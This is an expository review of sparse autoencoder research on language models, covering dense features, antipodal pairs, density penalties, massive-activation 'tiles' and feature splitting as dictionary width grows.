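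### A few dense features or a dense code

The densities of all the features in an SAE add up to its L0:

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, and $M$ is the number of features. With an L0 of 64, fewer than 640 features, or 2% of a dictionary of 32,768, can be active on more than 10% of tokens. The actual number can be lower. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that a public SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 105 dense features out of 16,384, or 0.6%.

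A code in which most features are dense is a different problem. In Tam's L1 run, an average tweet activated over 27,000 of the 32,768 features, which means at least 80% of the features must have been dense. The sparsity penalty had failed, so the density of any one feature in that run is not evidence about the language model.

The same state can be temporary. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes JumpReLU runs in which L0 hardly fell, and a stronger penalty seemed to have no effect, until about a billion tokens into training. If such a run were stopped early, dense features would be everywhere. Checking L0 first distinguishes this state from dense features in an otherwise sparse code, which the rest of the evidence here concerns.

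### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from SAE training or from the model itself. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and picked out the dense features. They then deleted the part of each activation that lies in the subspace spanned by these features' directions and trained a new SAE on the remainder. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

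At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense features, while the one trained without the sparse subspace still learned many. Dense features therefore depend on particular directions in the model's activations. If the training method produced them whatever the data, new ones should have formed in both cases. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

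The experiment does not show that each dense feature represents a concept. The comparison also does not control for variance, and dense features may account for much more of the variance in the activations than the same number of sparse ones. Deleting other directions with equal variance would test whether the result is specific to the dense subspace or due only to the amount of variance removed.

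Anthropic tested width more extremely than by doubling the dictionary, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses sparse features, but it predicts the outputs of certain layers instead of reconstructing the model's activations. Anthropic expected feature splitting to have broken dense features into sparser ones at that size. Dense features remained, and Anthropic found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest. Several concern grammar or punctuation, including content words, commas, and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. Anthropic presents these as informal findings, and a transcoder is not an SAE, but they are evidence against the idea that dense features exist only because dictionaries are too narrow.

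### Antipodal pairs

An SAE feature cannot have a negative value, so it can represent only one sign of a quantity. Suppose a model stores a quantity $t$ along one direction, with positive values on some tokens and negative values on others. An SAE can represent $t$ with two features that point in opposite directions, one with the value $t$ when $t$ is positive and the other with the value $-t$ when $t$ is negative. If $t$ is positive on about half of all tokens, each feature is active on up to about half of them.

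Sun and colleagues call these antipodal pairs and measure them with a score for each feature $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos\left(W_{enc}^{(i)}, W_{enc}^{(j)}\right)\cdot\cos\left(W_{dec}^{(i)}, W_{dec}^{(j)}\right)\right]$$

$W_{enc}^{(i)}$ and $W_{dec}^{(i)}$ are the feature's encoder and decoder directions. Opposite directions have a cosine of −1. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-identical features would also score highly, but the team checked that scores close to 1 arose only from opposite directions.

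Most dense features score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern holds for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), reports that the two members of a pair are never active together. Anthropic found no such pairs in its transcoder. The closest candidates were a feature for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, with a similarity of only −0.14. Transcoder directions describe effects on the model's output rather than its stored activations, so there is no strong reason to expect the same geometry.

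When a feature tracks a graded quantity, whether it is active on a token shows only which side of a cut-off the token falls on. Most of the information is in how strongly the feature activates. Precision and recall treat the feature as a yes-or-no detector, so they can make it look bad even when its activation accurately tracks the quantity on one side of the cut-off.

A more serious difficulty with labelling dense features one by one is that, in the workshop paper's experiments, SAEs trained from different random starting points recovered the same dense subspace but different features within it. Sparsity normally favours the directions that need the fewest active features. But when several signals are present on nearly every token, mixtures of them need about as many active features as the signals themselves, so the training loss is nearly the same for both. A dense feature can therefore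 belong to a real part of the model's representation and still point in a partly arbitrary direction.

### Six kinds of dense feature

To find out what dense features respond to, Sun and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's public SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 features. They sorted the dense features with automatic tests:

| Kind | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input |
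| Context-binding | Steering changes the topic in the expected direction in over 75% of cases where it changes |
| Output entropy | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where activations hardly affect the next-token scores directly |
| Next letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Part of speech | AUC above 0.75 between the feature's activity and whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
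| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction along which activations vary most |

Position features for sentences and paragraphs appear mainly before layer 10. They seem to track more than punctuation, because the paragraph features the team examined did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks. Predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence a token is, so it makes sense for this signal to be present on every token.

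The entropy features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the prediction is uncertain. These features lie in directions that have little direct effect on any token's score, but when strongly active they make the activation vector longer. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks its other components and brings the token scores closer together. Deleting one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the output. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as expected if these features raise entropy through rescaling. Some other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy.

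The part-of-speech test comes closest to measuring isolation. Many dense features in the early layers reach an AUC of about 0.8 for "meaningful words", which combines nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Since both variables are yes-or-no, this AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that are meaningful words (the feature's precision) and the share of inactive tokens that are not. An AUC of 0.8 is respectable for such a broad category but well short of isolation.

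A next-letter feature can have a clear effect on the model's predictions and still be a poor detector of the next letter. One such feature is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Far fewer than 16% of English words start with R, so the feature must usually be active when the next word starts with another letter. It may adjust the probability of R-words up or down without detecting that one is coming. The same layer contains both broad features like this and narrower ones, such as a feature for tokens starting with "br" that is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the narrower features to feature splitting.

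One antipodal pair of features usually represents most of the principal component. Changing the dictionary size or L0 neither removed such features nor added many more.

Together, the six kinds cover less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they cannot yet distinguish these from features that represent a dense signal. They also based their classification on only one model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer.

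### Features whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding features don't seem to have one fixed meaning. They are most common in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. In one document, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer; in another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues propose that such a pair works like a computer register, holding whichever topic is current.

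They tested this by steering. They gave Gemma a passage of at least 400 tokens and noted which phrases activated each feature in the pair. Gemma then continued the passage three times, once without steering and once steered towards each feature. To steer, they deleted both features' directions from the activation at the last token and added one back at twice its earlier strength in that passage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which feature's phrases each continuation resembled more, or whether this was unclear.

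Steering counted as evidence only if it changed the judgement, since an unsteered continuation might already favour one topic. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went in the intended direction. The judge's answers depended heavily on where the example phrases came from. For the eleven pairs that did best in the steering test, the judge called between 2.4% and 5.1% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same passage, and between 53.1% and 79.8% when they came from other passages.

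If each feature had one concrete meaning, such as healthcare, examples from any passage should have helped the judge. But the rise in unclear judgements does not prove that the meaning changes. A continuation shares names and subject matter with its own passage, so phrases from that passage will nearly always be easier to match. A feature with a fixed but abstract meaning, such as "the main subject rather than a side detail", could also produce this result, and Sun and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Running the same test on ordinary sparse features with known meanings would show how much of the rise comes from the procedure.

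The steering result is stronger evidence, because the same direction moved the text towards different specific topics in different passages. If the register explanation is right, these features will never isolate a concept in the usual sense, regardless of dictionary width or training length, and a label based on examples from one document would be wrong in the next.

### Penalties on high-frequency features

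The Google DeepMind team instead changed the training loss to discourage dense features. In their March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the usual L0 penalty depends only on the average density of features. One feature active on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 100 features active on 0.5% each. If the dense feature improves reconstruction more than the 100 sparse ones do, training will favour it.

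Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of each feature's density:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ is the density at which the extra term equals the ordinary one. If $p_0$ is 10%, a feature active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as about 570 features active on 0.5% each, compared with 100 without the extra term. The penalty on rare features barely changes.

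When the team tried this on SAEs with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, it removed nearly all the high-frequency features and left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, a decline they call modest, but still compared favourably with TopK SAEs. Automated interpretability scores stayed about the same or improved when the team weighted features by how often they are active. Without the weighting there was no clear pattern, since a few dense features hardly affect an average over 131,000.

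A small loss in reconstruction does not mean that the dense features were noise, because the SAE can represent the same signal by dividing one dense feature into several that each stay below the limit. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are unsure whether removing dense features is the right aim. In the discussion under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a commenter objected that the penalty could break up real dense subspaces while interpretability scores improved, and one of the researchers replied that something of this kind was quite plausible. Testing whether the penalised features still span the dense subspace that Sun and colleagues identified would check this directly.

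Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted a version of the penalty for its next public SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, report that an aggressive setting eliminates every feature active on more than 10% of tokens, and that higher-frequency features are slightly less interpretable. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the released Gemma Scope 2 models were trained with this penalty, so their scarcity of dense features is not evidence about Gemma 3 itself.

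A feature that is rarely active on the training text can also be active on most inputs in an experiment. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) applied one of these SAEs to Gemma 3 4B's activations at the end of 85 prompts, which asked whether a statement was coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. On average, 10.9 of the 16,384 features were active. Several features that looked selective for one type of statement, including two for coherent statements and two for contradictions, were active on nearly every prompt and varied only in how strongly they activated. This is probably because all the prompts shared a template and Lee read the activation at the same point in each.

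Some of these features mainly tracked the overall size of the activation, with correlations as strong as 0.91, so a difference in their average value between types of statement might have little to do with contradiction. By contrast, one feature was active on 9% of the paradox prompts (only three prompts) and on none of the others, which is high precision with low recall.

### Massive activations

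In Lee's data, a single direction accounted for 92.2% of the variance at that layer, and a prompt's position along it almost exactly equaled the length of the prompt's activation vector. Many language models have a similar direction, which comes from massive activations. These are extremely large values in a few components of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first. These values create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

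In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how this dominant direction, the first principal component (PC1), affects the evaluation of SAEs across ten language models. For most of the models, they trained five TopK SAEs with different random seeds. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

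In five of the models, the most important features were less reproducible than random ones. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

An SAE can reconstruct an amount $a$ along PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with two features that lean away from it by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides. In the second case, each feature has the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, and their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their values are, so nearly any angle works, and different runs find different solutions. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features "tiles".

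Paired tiles cancel each other's sideways error, so setting one to zero leaves a sideways error of $\frac{a}{2}\tan\theta$. At 60 degrees, this is 87% of the original amount $a$, which is already very large. In four models, the sideways error alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing a top-50 feature. A tile can therefore seem essential to the model without representing any concept.

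Tiles are not necessarily dense by the 10% standard, since in Llama 3.1 8B they are active almost only on the token that marks the start of a text. Like dense features, they come from a strong signal in the model, and the training objective determines how the SAE divides it up. Width made no difference here either, as doubling the dictionary for GPT-2 left the typical number of tiles at about 64.

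PC1 distorts measures of reconstruction as well. Let $w_1$ be its share of the variance. The unexplained share of the total variance, $U$, is a weighted average:

$$U_{total} = w_1\,U_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{rest}$$

SAEs reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1, $U_{rest}$, is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction of the total variance, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of that total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, which is about 890 times the overall unexplained fraction.

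The main remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 in every model, by 0.8–33.9%. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving features aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the active dictionary and brings matching rates to 77.5–96%.

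Another training option gives further evidence that the objective matters. Adding a penalty on the size of feature values to TopK training raised the matching rate in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. The penalty favours well-aligned features because two features at 60 degrees to PC1 need twice the total value of one that points along it. However, the number of partly aligned features also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per run, though most of them now recurred between runs.

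These problems barely affect the dense-feature results from Gemma 2 2B. PC1 explains less of the variance there (78% in the middle layer), and 87% of the top 50 features had a match without any remedy. The error outside PC1 is only a few percent higher than the reported error in the Gemma 2 SAEs that Sun and colleagues classified, but it is typically about twice the reported error in Gemma Scope 2.

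Better reconstruction and more reproducible rankings did not make features much better at detecting concepts. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 features for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Removing PC1 changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Automated descriptions of the most important features improved in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, where tiles had filled the ranking, but worsened in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

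## Dictionaries of one, four and thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had studied a one-layer model, and in 2023 researchers did not know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a model large enough to be useful. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. All three used ReLU and the same L1 penalty strength. Each had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

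| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Some dead features may just be very rare, since a feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead. By this measure, the largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

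The three dictionaries probably differed in amount of training as well as width. The team found that the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase both the number of features and the number of training steps, with features growing somewhat faster, and they chose the length of the 34-million-feature run on this basis. Each SAE went through its data once, so more steps meant more distinct data. Other differences between the dictionaries may therefore come partly from the amount of training.

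### Scoring specificity

Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic feature by counting Arabic characters. Counting characters doesn't work for a concept like neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Ratings ran from 0, when the text was unrelated to the feature's description, to 3, when the description cleanly identified the text. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences came from the largest dictionary, and those for transit infrastructure and tourist attractions came from the smallest.

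Claude rated text that strongly activated a feature as highly consistent with the feature's description, and text that weakly activated it as less consistent. For example, the Golden Gate feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature responds weakly to instructions about which holes to thread a mechanical part through. The Arabic feature showed the same pattern. The team had picked features that were easy to interpret, and two from each dictionary are too few to compare dictionary sizes.

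Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It generalised much better than the "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, which did not respond to the French phrase. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence is a very central example of a concept, and the feature could still miss weaker references.

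### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

The one-million-feature dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. The four-million-feature dictionary has two in its place, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven. In this pattern, called feature splitting, the new features have directions close to the original's but represent narrower concepts. The two larger dictionaries also include concepts missing from the smallest one. Both have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, while none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seems related to earthquakes.

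Splitting makes it harder for one feature to isolate the broad concept. Suppose the eleven features divide the original feature's cases equally and never activate on anything else. Each then detects San Francisco with perfect precision but only 9% recall, and its AUC is about 0.55. The larger dictionary would score worse on a test for San Francisco, although each of its features may detect a narrower concept very well.

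The training loss explains why a dictionary might not keep a general feature alongside the specific ones. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" and "bridge" along two perpendicular unit vectors. Two features, each with a value of 1, can reconstruct a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge with an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and only one feature is active instead of two. Unlike a narrow dictionary, a wide one has enough features to give each common combination its own, and every such feature lowers the loss.

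When a broad feature splits, the activations still contain the broad concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation as an example. After a general punctuation feature splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, each of their directions still contains the part that means "punctuation mark". But the dictionary no longer has a feature that a researcher could read as punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that category. In feature absorption, by contrast, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples of the concept.

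Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general reason. In the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty, no feature is active only when another feature is also active. A feature for San Francisco and a feature for its bridges would break this rule, because the bridge feature would be active only when the San Francisco feature was. Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that language models lack hierarchies of concepts, since the method would split a hierarchy even if the model had one. The proof concerns an ideal dictionary. Trained SAEs satisfy the conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on data that differ from it.

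### Concept frequency and coverage

To measure how many concepts the dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept or part of it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

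They then tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the training data. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That was a little under one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the number of training tokens must also grow in proportion to the number of features.

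This is the clearest benefit of widening the dictionary, and dead features reduce it. If all 34 million features had been live, the rule would have put the threshold at concepts nearly three times rarer.

The rule covers concepts that a single unambiguous word can name. It gives no reason to expect that widening the dictionary would add a feature for reasoning, because reasoning text is common enough to be well above the threshold even for a small dictionary. The test is also weaker than a test of isolation, because it counts a concept as covered when a feature's description names it, regardless of the feature's precision and recall. A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. The team points out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

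### Reconstruction and quality in the GPT-4 dictionaries

In the same year, Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction improves with width on activations from GPT-4. For TopK SAEs with $n$ features, of which $k$ are active, they fitted this formula to the error at the end of training:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With 32 active features, the formula gives 0.356 for a million features and 0.299 for 16 million. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the part of the error that depends on $n$ by about 11%, while the rest stays at 0.199.

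Gao and colleagues were not sure at first that such a floor should exist, but they suggest that some of the activation may be noise or have a structure that sparse features cannot represent. A dictionary of unlimited width could store every activation, so the floor cannot be a strict limit. Over the widths they tested, however, adding features gave diminishing returns.

The dictionary of 16 million features had only 7% dead features, so it had more live ones than Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million. The team started each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died. A high share of dead features is therefore mostly a training problem, not a sign that the SAE has run out of concepts to find.

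A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still lose much of what the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with this dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the more common measure, which compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting all activations to zero does.

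The team measured feature quality separately and mostly on GPT-2 small. More features generally improved the results there, including how well simple token patterns predicted when a feature was active. In GPT-4, however, the researchers found that many features still responded to unrelated things when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. They hoped that better methods, more features and more training tokens would fix this. They also warned that overly broad descriptions become a bigger problem as the number of features grows, because the features become more specific.

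### Inserting features from a larger dictionary

When a dictionary doubles in size, the new features could represent missing concepts or divide up old ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found a way to distinguish the two cases. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, using the same 300 million tokens. As the dictionaries grew, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

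They then took one feature at a time from a larger SAE and added its contribution to the reconstruction of a smaller one. The error fell if the feature supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if the feature duplicated information already represented there. The result depended largely on how similar the feature's decoder direction was to the closest one in the smaller SAE. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, so the researchers classed these as novel and the rest as versions of existing features.

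The method can turn the smaller dictionary into the larger one. The researchers first added all the novel features, then replaced groups of old features with their counterparts from the larger SAE. In the step from 768 to 1,536 features, adding the novel features lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the total difference between the two SAEs. The replacements mainly reduced the number of active features, because the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely.

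One novel feature responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary evidently lacked a feature for the phrase, rather than having one that was too broad.

Bussmann and colleagues summarise the study as finding that only a third of the features in a doubled dictionary represent novel concepts. That third is measured against the whole larger dictionary, so it would mean two new features for every three added. In the step from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features (43%) fell below the similarity threshold, and the other 879 were versions of features in the smaller dictionary. Most of the growth in this step therefore went to new information.

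These shares depend on the threshold, which the researchers set by inspection at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Two GPT-2 SAEs of equal size differed in about 6% of their features by the same standard, so a small part of the novelty is unrelated to width.

### New features made from old concepts

A feature can also be new because it combines concepts that the smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours them if the dictionary is large enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, switching to combinations increases the number of features from 20 to 100 without adding any colours or shapes.

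To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

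The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so an Einstein feature may still contain something specific to Einstein. A feature that combines several concepts can also isolate that combination. But a wide dictionary may make "scientist" harder to find by spreading its cases over features for hundreds of individual people.

Leask and colleagues also trained probes on the best single feature for each of eight labelled datasets. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with dictionary width, and the pattern differed between datasets. One would expect this if widening the dictionary creates features for some concepts and splits other concepts across several features.

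*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) considers how splitting affects measurements of a feature's role inside the model. A smaller share of features passed its tests in Llama 3.1 8B, which had the larger dictionary. One possible explanation it gives is that when several features jointly represent one concept, each contributes a scaled-down signal and can miss a cut-off that a single feature would pass. That would apply to features that are active together, because narrow features that activate on different inputs each carry the full signal when active.

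### Concepts that form a continuous surface

Some concepts have no natural number of parts. In GPT-2, for instance, the activations for the days of the week form a cycle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studied how SAEs handle such concepts by training small SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs covered the circle with features that each responded to one arc. Adding features shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, until there were dozens of features.

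An SAE with $N$ features then faces a problem of allocation. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ features, training should minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss that remains on that concept. If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and the dictionary covers the $N$ most frequent concepts. This fits the frequency thresholds in Claude 3 Sonnet. But if $L_i$ keeps falling slowly, another feature for a common continuous concept can reduce the loss more than the first feature for a rare one.

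Michaud and colleagues assume that a concept's frequency falls with its rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of features devoted to it. The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$ if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds five times as many concepts. In one simulation, most of a dictionary's 100 million features went to a single continuous concept, and the dictionary found only 3 million concepts.

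They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments give reasons to doubt it. Every point on a circle or sphere is equally far from the centre, but when that distance varied, as it does if a concept can be present more or less strongly, the SAEs stopped adding features at about two per dimension. Crowding should also produce many features with nearly identical directions, but they found few of these in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

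Their estimate of $\alpha$ for real dictionaries seems too high. Feature frequencies in two Gemma SAEs follow power laws in rank with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula that exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the number of concepts would grow as fast as width. However, feature frequencies may be a poor guide to concept frequencies because features split.

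Dorrell shows that splitting has no natural end under an L1 penalty. With enough features, the optimal dictionary gives each separate direction in the data its own feature. The argument requires at least $N(N+1)/2$ features for $N$ activations, or about 500,000 features for 1,000 activations. Real SAEs usually have far fewer features than activations, so the result applies to dictionaries much wider, relative to their data, than most in current use.

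### A small network in which the count levels off

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether the number of features keeps growing with dictionary size when the task has only a few concepts. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to judge whether groups of four bits contain an odd number of ones, then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 features on those networks. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising at every size, which the researchers attribute to splitting. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

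This is probably compatible with the argument that a sparsity penalty causes splitting. A very weak penalty probably permits a different kind of division, in which several redundant features are active together, because this adds almost nothing to the loss. A stronger penalty prevents that but still favors a single feature for each common combination.

The count is also not the number of features in use. Bereska and colleagues calculate

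$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a feature's share of all activation. Ten equally active features give a count of 10. If one of them splits into two equal halves, the count rises to 10.7, but a new feature with 0.1% of the activation raises it only to 10.06. A dictionary could therefore gain many rare features while the count stays nearly level. The bit task has few rare concepts to find, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet knows boroughs and chemical elements that even 34 million features did not cover. The result shows that growth is avoidable when the concepts are few and the penalty is suitable. It doesn't predict a ceiling for language.

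### Five coffee features in Llama 3.1 8B

If splitting produces distinct narrower concepts, the resulting features should respond to different text. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using a public SAE with about 32,000 features for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the features have automated descriptions that mention coffee. For each of these, the researchers chose ten phrases to fit its description, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the feature about cafés, and measured how strongly all five features responded to them.

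| Phrases chosen for | That feature's score | Highest score among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee (7546) | 0.48 | 3.38, from 15276 |
| Coffee and related terms (9463) | 2.02 | 2.02, from 9463 |
| Coffee-related experiences (15276) | 0.86 | 1.81, from 17350 |
| Cafés and coffee culture (17350) | 4.18 | 4.18, from 17350 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance (28590) | 1.09 | 4.16, from 9463 |

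Only two of the five features responded more strongly than the other four to their own phrases, and guessing would get one right on average. Features also showed some activation in 18 of the 20 cases where they were paired with another feature's phrases. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are unsuitable for telling these features apart, and suggest that the five belong to one cluster that the SAE has split.

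The second conclusion is less certain, because the test used only one dictionary and did not check whether a smaller one had a single coffee feature. The five features may also differ in ways their labels don't describe. For example, feature 7546 responds to words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" by itself. A list of isolated phrases could hardly activate it, so its low score reflects a wrong label more than a lack of selectivity.

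The specific part of a label thus needs its own test. General text about coffee cannot show whether a feature tracks coffee's cultural significance, because neighbouring features respond to the same text. Three features in different layers share the description "references to coffee" but respond differently, and the one in layer 29 activates on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers found more than 150 features across all 32 layers whose descriptions mention coffee, but this count is weak evidence of how many coffee concepts the model has.

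### Later comparisons of width

Newer comparisons mostly favour medium-sized dictionaries or a change in training. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Ordinary SAEs often did worse on the benchmark tasks as they grew, while Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost all of them. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few thousand features must reconstruct the activations without the rest, so general features stay useful even as the dictionary adds more specific ones. At an L0 of 40, this requirement lowered explained variance from 72% to 70%. Part of the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage comes from the two concept-removal measures that Chanin later advised against using.

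*Med-SegLens* (2026) compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector for a model that outlines structures in medical images. The smallest had broad features that were harder to interpret, the largest had more feature splitting and many more dead features, and the middle size gave the best balance. Dead features depend heavily on the training method, so part of the disadvantage at the largest size might be avoidable.

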